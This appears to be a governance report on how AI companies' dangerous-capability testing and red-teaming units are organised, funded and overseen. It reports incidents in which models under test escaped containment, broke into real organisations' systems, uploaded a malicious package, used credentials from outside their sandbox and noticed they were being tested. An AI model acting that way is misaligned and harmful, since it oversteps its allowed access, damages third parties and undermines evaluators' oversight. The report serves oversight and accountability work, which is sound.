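# Holding dangerous-capability testing and offensive-research teams inside AI companies to account

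## What these units do and what accountability means for them

Companies that develop advanced AI models employ teams to find out how much damage those models could do. These teams run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. Some also do offensive research, using models to find or build ways of attacking real systems, usually so that someone can fix the weakness first. In this report, a testing unit is a team that does either kind of work. The company depends on the unit to learn whether a model is safe to release, and the unit works with versions of the model that the public never gets.

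This work is only a few years old. In 2022 Anthropic's published red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, relied on crowdworkers. In 2023 the company joined White House commitments to test for biological and cyber risks, and its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described more than 150 hours of probing by biosecurity experts and announced a team to continue it. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that by March 2025 its best model had outscored expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and could hack at about the level of an undergraduate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded 73% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 7 April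 2026, reported a "striking leap" in scores, and at first only a handful of organisations could use the model. In July OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' real systems. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reported that by late September OpenAI had disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

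### A cyber test

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a known security flaw into a working attack, or exploit. It uses 898 flaws from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. Academics designed the test. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped with some of the experiments.

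In each run, the model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the later repair. It works in a container, a walled-off software environment, and can send requests to a target machine. The researchers have hidden a secret string, the flag, on that machine, where only code with forbidden privileges can read it. The model has two hours to submit the flag. If it succeeds, a second AI agent reads the transcript (the record of what the model wrote and did) and rejects the run if the model got in through a different, easier flaw. The score is the number of flaws that pass both checks.

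With the software's standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero. The experimenters disabled the models' own safeguards throughout. By November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 had solved 341 of a set of 869 tasks, according to Anthropic's system card, as reported in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

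Units run these tests in large numbers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Other tests are longer. UK AISI built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, which would take a human about 20 hours.

### A biology test

Biology testers cannot let a model make a pathogen to see whether it can, so they use exam questions, design exercises and expert opinion instead. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, and the one for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a set of these tests. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon, and whether it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists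 whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. For much of this work, the testers used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of the model, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology exam that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that could evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting every criterion for one of ten pathogens. It also made eight attempts at an RNA design exercise, which an outside firm graded on the rubric it had used for 57 human participants. Experts who had worked with the model rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert).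 The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

Anthropic concluded that the model may well be able to help with known weapons, and kept the matching protections in place. It also concluded that the model could not replace the specialists, because reviewers found its ideas unoriginal and its scientific judgement poor, even though it had beaten the marks set for it on most of the automated tests. Biology verdicts are much more a matter of opinion than cyber scores, which count captured flags, so it matters a good deal who the reviewers are.

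### Offensive research and product red-teaming

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes both a dangerous-capability test and offensive research. In Anthropic's test, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that others had already published. The testers knew the answers beforehand, and the test gave them a score. Anthropic also spent the year working with Mozilla to find flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. This offensive research reveals weaknesses in software that people are using, so somebody has to decide whom to tell and when. The two kinds of work can overlap in a single run. A model that captures an ExploitGym flag through an unintended flaw fails the test, but it may have found a flaw that nobody has repaired.

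In ordinary product red-teaming, the red team tries to trick the version that customers get, and the company learns whether its safeguards hold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with looser and stricter safeguards respectively, Anthropic reported how well the model performed on cyber tasks separately from how the cyber safeguards stood up to attack.

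### Why testers reduce safeguards

Fable 5 has classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests. When they detect a request related to hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anyone who tested it as sold would have measured the effect of the classifiers and learned little about the underlying model.

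*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the usual reason why an ability matters even when a model's refusals keep it from the public: even people with few resources can get past those refusals, either with a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model) or by training the model a little further. The Forum accepts that this reason could stop applying once models become much harder to steal and to jailbreak.

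Tests differ in how many safeguards they remove. In the cyber runs that led to Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models ran without classifiers or monitoring but kept their safety training. A helpful-only model lacks that training too, and it is an imperfect proxy for the finished model. Anthropic found that its helpful-only Mythos 5.1 still refused occasionally, and it suspected that the model's scientific weaknesses were worse in that version, which modestly lowered its confidence in the biology conclusion.

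Testing a model without its safeguards avoids distorting the measurement, but it leaves the test environment as the only protection. Anthropic wrote that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained"; the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did to three organisations in 2026. A capable model may also defeat the containment. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

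Testers sometimes loosen containment on purpose. In a UK AISI exercise that OpenAI described, the cyber classifiers were off and OpenAI's models had internet access so that they could look for tools as a real attacker would. The exercise became one of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed.

People could also misuse the models these units test. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* raises the possibility that an insider misuses such a model or an outsider gains access to it. Testing units routinely have this version of a model on their machines.

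### What accountability means

People use the word accountability for almost any virtue in an organisation. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in a sense that an observer can check. He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences.

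Scholars have disputed whether that last element belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Consequences can include praise, a veto or bad publicity as well as penalties, and they may come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office reports to a parliament that can act. Transparency alone is not accountability, since no particular body has to examine what an organisation publishes.

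In an ExploitGym test inside OpenAI, for example, the actor is the testing unit. Its forum could be the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews capability findings and safeguards and advises the leadership, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The unit would have to explain which safeguards it removed and why, what the test environment could reach, who was watching, and what they did when something looked odd. To question that explanation properly, the forum would need the transcripts and somebody able to read them. It would then judge whether the precautions were good enough, and that judgment would need to have consequences. The unit might lose permission to run the test until it had repaired the environment, or it might get the money to repair it.

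In July 2026, models in such a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards said that it would go over its completed review with both bodies, and that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its controls. A briefing provides an explanation, but whether it amounts to accountability depends on what the committee can ask and whether an unfavourable judgement would change anything.

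A unit should account for both its findings and its conduct, but outsiders mostly see the findings. Anthropic explained its biology verdict on Mythos 5.1 at length, and MCNAIR was able to publish an outside review of it. An outside reviewer can question and judge the verdict but cannot make Anthropic answer, and the most likely consequence for the company is some damage to its reputation. Test scores also don't show how the unit conducted itself, such as who had access to the helpful-only model during the test.

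Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact. Permission to run a test is, strictly speaking, a different control, but it makes the later judgement easier because the forum can compare what the unit did with what it had permission to do.

### Three roles that pull apart

A testing unit is a check on the company. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the clearest example. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for the model, then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later.

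The unit's own work also creates risk. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

The unit also produces work that the company wants. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its red team's work "helps us move faster, not slower", since plans and thresholds settled in advance let it proceed with confidence. One of its researchers worked with academics on Incalmo, a set of tools that enabled existing models to attack realistic networks successfully. Mozilla's praise for the Firefox work accompanied the launch of Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic sells the model's bug-finding to businesses in a product called Claude Security. Even an alarming result can be good advertising. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked whether the alarm over Mythos Preview was hype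 and found some substance to it, putting the model about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. The commercial pressure on a unit runs in both directions, because a high score helps to sell the model but may also oblige the company to add costly protections under its safety framework (its published policy on what test results require).

Independence makes the unit a better check. In the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of the higher threshold. The blogger thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. If nobody sets that number in advance, testers whose careers depend on the launch have a lot of freedom to interpret the results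 in its favor. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep assessment teams apart from development teams. It also describes separating assessors from the people who make the final decision as a way to shield the assessors from project pressures.

The same distance can weaken supervision of the risks a unit creates. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on dedicated infrastructure, apart from customer data and sensitive internal systems. In the runs that went wrong, an outside partner had supplied the test environment, which had an open path to the internet. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, but neither company noticed the open path until Anthropic's review in late July. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner and to insufficient checks and monitoring. It did not blame the unit's independence, and the case does not prove that independence was the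 cause. But a test environment with fictional targets, separated from valuable systems, had seemed low-risk. Anthropic now holds that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system in which its models run. A unit can be free to reach its own conclusions about a model and still have to follow rules set by others on networks, access and monitoring.

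## Where the unit sits in the company and who pays for it

The manager above a testing unit usually decides whom it hires, who gets promoted, how much computing time it has and whether it continues to exist. If that manager is also responsible for launch dates, they have a reason not to want bad news from the unit. A unit whose manager has nothing to do with building models can report freely, but the engineers may not read its reports until it is too late to change anything.

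A developer can keep its testers in one central team under a head of safety, spread them across other teams, or put them on the policy or public-benefit side of the company. It could also set them up as a separate legal entity. OpenAI began with a central team and has moved a long way towards spreading its testers across other teams. Anthropic put its best-known testing unit under its head of policy and later moved it.

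### One central team

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, led by MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, in October 2023 as part of its contribution to a British summit on AI safety. The team combined capability tests, forecasting and internal red-teaming, and covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum that December that the company wanted to move beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-based predictions.

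Later that month OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and assigned the team most of the work it described. The team would run the tests, keep a scorecard of current risk levels, manage safety drills and work with another team on outside audits. It would also collect recommended protections from the security, policy and alignment teams and include them in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group.

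One reason to keep all this in a single team is that the risks combine. The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* acknowledged that its risk categories would probably interact, and the second version (2025) gives an example. A model that is good at hacking and can also work unsupervised for long stretches might get round the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would damage the company's ability to track every other risk. A biologist testing that model needs to know what the cyber testers found, and in a central team somebody has the job of passing that on. People inside and outside the company also know whom to ask about a result.

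The head of such a team normally chooses its staff, but the head's superiors set the budget and can replace the head or close the team. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly, according to an April 2025 account in Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the team day to day. By April 2025 Candela had also left the post, apparently by choice. The public found out from his LinkedIn page, where he wrote that he had become an intern on a healthcare team.

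Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness in December 2025. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. He held the job for about five months, and none of the three men lasted a year in it.

That turnover matters because a central team's influence depends heavily on its leader's standing. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". If that was right, the team lost most of its influence when the company moved him, although it kept its name, staff and written duties.

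### Specialists spread across several teams

When Candela stepped down, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. Its leaders would rotate through one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. This reorganisation came more than a year before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness.

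That division makes some sense, since a committee that does not run the tests can judge them more freely. But a chair with a one-year term may leave before anyone can see whether a judgement was right. Obsolete also noted that the new framework did not name the committee's members. A former employee wrote to the newsletter that safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that even from inside it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. This is one anonymous account, but it describes the confusion one would expect when several teams share a duty that used to belong to one.

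In July 2026 OpenAI changed its organisation chart again. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, according to a memo first reported by Wired and summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Glaese, who had been head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. A commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. If so, every warning from the safety teams passes up through Chen, whose organisation builds the models.

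Chen argued that OpenAI was training models much faster than before and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. Holmes had taken the same idea seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* in 2024, after OpenAI moved its Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics of the 2026 change replied that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately.

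Chen and his critics were mostly talking about different stages of a model's development. A specialist who sits with the researchers can influence a model while they are still deciding how to train it, when changing course is fairly easy. In the week before a launch, a bad result may cost the company a great deal, so it helps if the specialist's boss is not responsible for the schedule. A company could get some of both benefits by seating its testers among the researchers while someone else decides their pay, promotion and dismissal.

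Without that protection, research managers decide the specialists' careers, and testing shares its budget with other work. A manager can then weaken the unit without closing it, for example by moving the biology lead to more urgent work for a few months and never filling the gap.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the site, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies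 Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Much of this is agreed. The Financial Times wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas including biology and cyber, and The Next Web treats that arrangement as undisputed. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower subject, the implications of AI that improves itself. The spokesperson said that the subject leads report to Jain and did not mention a head of Preparedness.

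OpenAI has kept the specialists from the 2023 design and given them a common manager, but it seems to have removed the separate head. Jain has much other work, since her job under Heidecke covered model alignment and the reward systems used in training as well as preparedness tests. Whether the group is still a team depends partly on how the word is defined. An assessor would learn more by asking who now writes the combined report that Preparedness was required to send the Safety Advisory Group, and whether that person can send it without a research manager's approval.

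The Next Web also gave reasons for the change. With a central risk team, people can end up filing warnings instead of acting on them, and the team's assessors may be far from the people who know the model best. Putting the analysis next to the engineering addresses both problems, and many security organisations have done this. But the site also noted that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could identify Preparedness as responsible for a decision, whereas OpenAI had not said who the new subject leads were.

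On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the top level in its framework, in a forthcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days, and it slowed the model down. OpenAI could therefore still run the tests and act on an unwelcome result under the new arrangement, whatever had happened to the team at the end of July.

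The Next Web suggested judging OpenAI by whether it announces the next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. By that measure, the company has done reasonably well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. But in these cases the leadership agreed to stop. It is harder to know what would happen if a subject lead wanted a pause and Glaese or Chen did not.

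The people have also changed quickly. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Agarwal left in July, and that the head of ethics, the chief futurist and Heidecke had also left, as OpenAI prepared to go public. One of Axios' sources described the wider executive departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Even if that is right, a unit whose reporting line changes every few months is hard to hold to account, because the manager who approved a test may not be there to explain it.

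### A team on the policy side

Anthropic formed its Frontier Red Team in 2022. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models*, reported that the team had about 15 researchers and was led by Logan Graham, a former adviser to the British prime minister. They tested for misuse in biology and cybersecurity and for risks from autonomous systems. The team sat in the policy division under Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, while the company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. Clark called this placement a "very intentional decision" and said the team's job was to produce evidence for both the company's decisions and public debate.

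The team also had to publicise its findings. Graham told Goldman that he knew of no other team explicitly tasked with finding such risks as fast as possible and telling the world about them. The team started its own blog, and one of its researchers spoke at DEF CON, a hacker convention, about how well Claude had done in hacking contests. According to Goldman, the comparable teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical security and research.

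The team sat with the policy staff but still influenced release decisions. Its assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections than any earlier model, including tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and blocks on questions about chemical and nuclear weapons. A founder's backing probably helped. Under this arrangement, the head of policy has the main say over the team's staff and budget and is not personally responsible for getting the next model released. The weakness is that a policy division does not train models, so its testers depend on engineers elsewhere in the company for access to the model and changes to it.

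But a head of policy has an interest too, which is to persuade governments. Vivid evidence of danger helps with that if the company is asking for rules on dangerous models. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the placement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy".

Hiring also affects the results. Graham described the people who chose to join as probably more "AGI-pilled" than most, meaning more convinced that AI models will keep getting better. They have been right so far, but a group selected for that belief may lean towards the more dramatic reading of an ambiguous result. A manager who wants a balanced assessment therefore has to hire a few sceptics on purpose.

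### The move to the Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team from the policy division into a new body called the Anthropic Institute, along with two other research groups, one on AI's effects on society and one on the economy. Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Public Policy became a separate organisation under Sarah Heck, with positions to advance on issues including model safety, export controls and protecting households from higher energy bills.

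The Institute is an internal think tank that had about 30 people at its launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. If the red team still had about 15 members, it made up about half of the Institute. The team brought its offensive research with it, including its work on flaws in Firefox. Techzine's *Anthropic launches institute for AI risks* adds that the team had also tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit such flaws.

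Since the separation from Public Policy, the same executive no longer runs both the team and Anthropic's campaign on export controls. The team's current page, *Frontier Red Team*, lists research on the spread of advanced cyber capabilities that features GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. If one executive ran both the research and the campaign, readers would have good reason to wonder whether the campaign had influenced the research. They now have somewhat less reason, but Clark still runs the team, and he ran policy until March.

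Some of Anthropic's testing also takes place outside the Institute. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes another team that tests whether models stay honest and harmless and manages the risks of unexpected behaviour. That team's page, not the red team's, includes an assessment of the year's cybersecurity incidents and an October 2026 investigation of unintended actions by Claude. Anthropic therefore has specialists in more than one part of the company, much as OpenAI does. It also has a second group that can investigate when a test run by the first goes wrong.

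### What publicity does to incentives

A mandate to publish gives a testing unit some protection. Once outsiders expect regular findings, they may notice when the findings stop, and a company that wants to suppress a result has to overrule people whose job is to release it. OpenAI's history suggests what can happen without such a mandate. Miles Brundage led its AGI Readiness team, named for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. When he resigned in October 2024, he cited limits on what he could publish, and the company broke up the team. Fortune (2024) recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

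Publicity also gives a unit a reason to look for striking results. A model that breaks into a simulated bank makes a better conference talk than one that fails to. Researchers who build their reputations on such talks will tend to pick tests that might produce one, even when the company would learn more from a duller test. Anthropic's red team has published some comic failures along with its successes, including one in which Claude began musing about the philosophy of security when it was overwhelmed. But these failures also make good stories, which uneventful tests usually don't.

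Goldman described the red team's role as finding risks, telling the public about them and marketing the company as safe. Wendy Anderson, a former US defence official, told her that trust often speeds up growth and helps determine who gets the most sensitive contracts. Clark said the work was mainly for safety insights, but he expected it to lead eventually to "a far larger market" for AI.

The findings can still be true even if the company likes them. Publicity mainly distorts which results get reported. A company can reduce the problem by listing its planned tests in advance and then reporting every result, including the dull ones, while withholding details that would help an attacker. It can also keep the tests private. Clark told Goldman that he trusted some of the team's scores because nobody had published the tests, so models could not have learned the answers.

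A mandate to publish findings does not cover the unit's own conduct, and publishing an account of a badly run test does not help the team's reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish accounts of their 2026 incidents. A sensible mandate would require an account of every such incident and give the decision about publishing it to somebody outside the unit.

### A separate legal entity

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has put its testing unit into a separate company or charity. Such a body would have its own directors, who would hire its chief executive and approve its accounts. The developer could not directly fire a tester or reassign one to the product, so this arrangement would give careers inside the unit the strongest protection available.

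It would be weaker on everything else, because the developer would still own the models, the computers and probably the money. A developer that disliked the unit's findings could give it an older model, or allow three days for a test that needs three weeks. The founding agreement would have to specify access, computing time and notice of new models, and run for several years so that the developer could not use each renewal as a threat. Legal separation also complicates responsibility for harm. If a test run by the subsidiary broke into another firm's systems, each company could blame the other, unless the agreement said in advance who owned the test environment and who had to monitor it.

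OpenAI has used bodies that cross company lines to make decisions about models, but not to test them. In 2023 it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main backer. OpenAI (2023) said the board approved either company's decisions to deploy models above a certain capability level. The board reviewed GPT-4, but it did not deal with earlier steps, such as deciding whether to train a model, and those steps include most of the dangerous testing. The board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions also belongs to a separate entity, the OpenAI Foundation, while the testers remain employees of the business. A separate overseer is easier to set up than a separate laboratory because it needs far less equipment and far fewer people.

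### Staff, pay and shares

Published headcounts are small and hard to compare. According to Graham's CV, which appeared on the US Congress's website in December 2025, he built a team of 15 researchers and "dozens of external contractors". Counting only employees would leave out more than half the people doing the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there, only about 16 were left by that August (Fortune, 2024). His figure comes from a critic and covers safety researchers generally, not just the Preparedness team. He described people "individually giving up", not a purge. A unit can lose half its capacity this way without any change to the organisation chart, so a board should ask for the number of filled posts and the rate of departures as well as the chart.

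The best-documented salary is that of OpenAI's head of preparedness, advertised in 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity. The amount suggests that OpenAI took the post seriously, or at least expected it to be hard to fill. Altman warned candidates that the job would be stressful.

Testers' equity is more of a problem. ETV Bharat reported that a recent share buyback valued OpenAI at $852 billion and that a stock market listing might value it at up to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, ignoring any new shares, an employee's existing stake would gain about 17%. A tester who finds something serious shortly before the listing could delay that gain for every employee with equity, including the tester.

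Equity can also give testers a reason to want honest tests, because a disaster that sank the company while they still held stock would wipe out their shares. That incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on other people, such as the firms that models broke into in 2026. Paying testers entirely in cash would remove the conflict of interest, but a rival offering shares might then hire them away. A company could instead give testers shares that they cannot sell for several years, and have someone without a large stake sign the final assessment.

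### Computing time and the Superalignment promise

Testing uses a lot of computing power. A single pass through ExploitGym can take almost 1,800 hours of model time, and a careful tester will want several passes. Faster development also means more testing. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI was to repeat its tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, and to test versions specially trained for the misuse in question. A unit with a fixed computing allowance therefore has less for each model as the company trains more models.

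The testing unit may also have less time. Obsolete relayed an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous and that describing its testing as reduced was not very fair.

An obvious remedy is to reserve a share of computing power in advance. OpenAI once promised to do this for Superalignment, which was not a testing unit but a research team looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. In October 2023 OpenAI restated that it planned to dedicate "20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023" to the effort, and it had set itself four years to solve the problem.

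People often shorten this to 20% of the company's computing power, which makes it sound larger than it was. The 20% was a share of OpenAI's total as of June 2023, so if that total had then quadrupled, the promised amount would have been only 5% of the new total. The statement also gave no timetable, so the team could have received most of its share in the fourth year without OpenAI violating the wording. Nor did it specify who would measure what the team got.

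Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to products. Obsolete later cited Fortune's reporting that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. OpenAI might have argued that it still had three of the four years left to provide it, but that argument no longer applied once it had dissolved the team.

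For a testing unit, the lesson is mostly about how to word the commitment to reserve computing power. The reserve should be a share of the company's current computing power, recalculated every quarter. It should also come with a place in the queue, because an allowance is of little use if product teams always go first. Someone outside research and product should measure how much the unit actually used and report the figure to the board. The reserve should be assigned to the testing function rather than to a particular team, so that if the company breaks up the team, the computing power passes to whoever takes over the tests.

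Clark has argued that safety spending is a profit centre, not a cost centre, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIと社会課題の研究機関「Anthropic Institute」を設立* (2026). The Decoder reported that he also had "no concerns" about research funding, although Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies after the US government had labelled it a supply chain risk. A unit that brings in revenue is harder to cut. At OpenAI, Altman has told staff to drop what he calls side quests and concentrate on ChatGPT, and a team that attracts customers is unlikely to be treated as a side quest.

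But the argument supports only safety work that sells, such as finding flaws in a customer's software. It doesn't support biology tests whose results keep a model off the market for two months, or rebuilding a test environment that has worked so far. A unit doing that kind of work needs funding that doesn't depend on what it finds. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test is whether the company will put its business interests second when its own policy team raises a legitimate national security concern.

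The companies have published very little that would let an outsider check these arrangements. The only sum in OpenAI's announcement of the Preparedness team was a prize of $25,000 in credits for using its models, offered to each of up to ten people who thought of new ways to misuse AI. Anthropic's announcement of the Institute named three prominent recruits. Neither announcement gave the unit's annual budget or its share of computing power, or explained how the company would handle company stock held by testers.

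## Approving a dangerous test before it runs

Someone in every testing unit decides that a test can go ahead, even if only in an informal message. A written approval records what the testers may do, under what conditions, and who agreed to it. Writing it also makes people think about the dangers while they can still easily change the plan.

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary guide for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, meaning models that act on their own through software tools. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want a structured risk assessment before an evaluation starts, and want leaders to let it start or resume only when they are satisfied with the risk. Under that standard, the leader could be a research chief whose launch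 is waiting for the result, and leaders would not have to write down why they were satisfied.

### What the approval has to settle

The form should begin with the question the test will answer. "How good is the model at hacking?" is too vague to review, because almost any extra access might help answer it. If the testers ask whether the model can take over a particular simulated network in 12 hours, a reviewer can check whether each request for access serves that purpose. The reviewer can also ask whether a safer test would answer the question. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, the developer may not need the dangerous test.

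The approval should also specify the exact version of the model and the safeguards that the testers will remove. Permission to test one model without its classifiers shouldn't carry over to a more capable successor.

The approval then lists the permitted targets by address and the permitted actions, and forbids everything else. The testers have to tell the agent about these limits and also build them into the network. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both clear instructions on scope and rules and a strict allowlist (a list of the only addresses the agent can reach), with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They advise designing the controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. Instructions can also mislead an agent. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a 2026 case in which testers told a model that it had no internet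 access when it did. Their fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model attacked the real site as though it were still inside the exercise.

The form names the people who can use the model and read the transcripts, including any contractor's staff. It also describes the worst plausible harm. The testers should assume that the model is as capable as they suspect and will use every permission it has. Their description should be specific enough for the reviewer to assess, such as "The agent breaks into another company through the server that supplies its software" rather than "Reputational damage."

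One named person should approve the test. A committee can advise, but if its members approve the test jointly, each can later avoid responsibility by saying they had doubts. The approver shouldn't work on the test or need its result for a launch.

The approval should set an expiry date, say who has the right to halt a run, and list conditions for stopping, such as any attempt to reach an unlisted address. It should end early if the model or test environment changes, or after an emergency stop. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents.

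### A permission that nobody revisited

UK AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the behaviour to 25–28 July. The institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. The cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. Both choices were standard in AISI's cyber testing.

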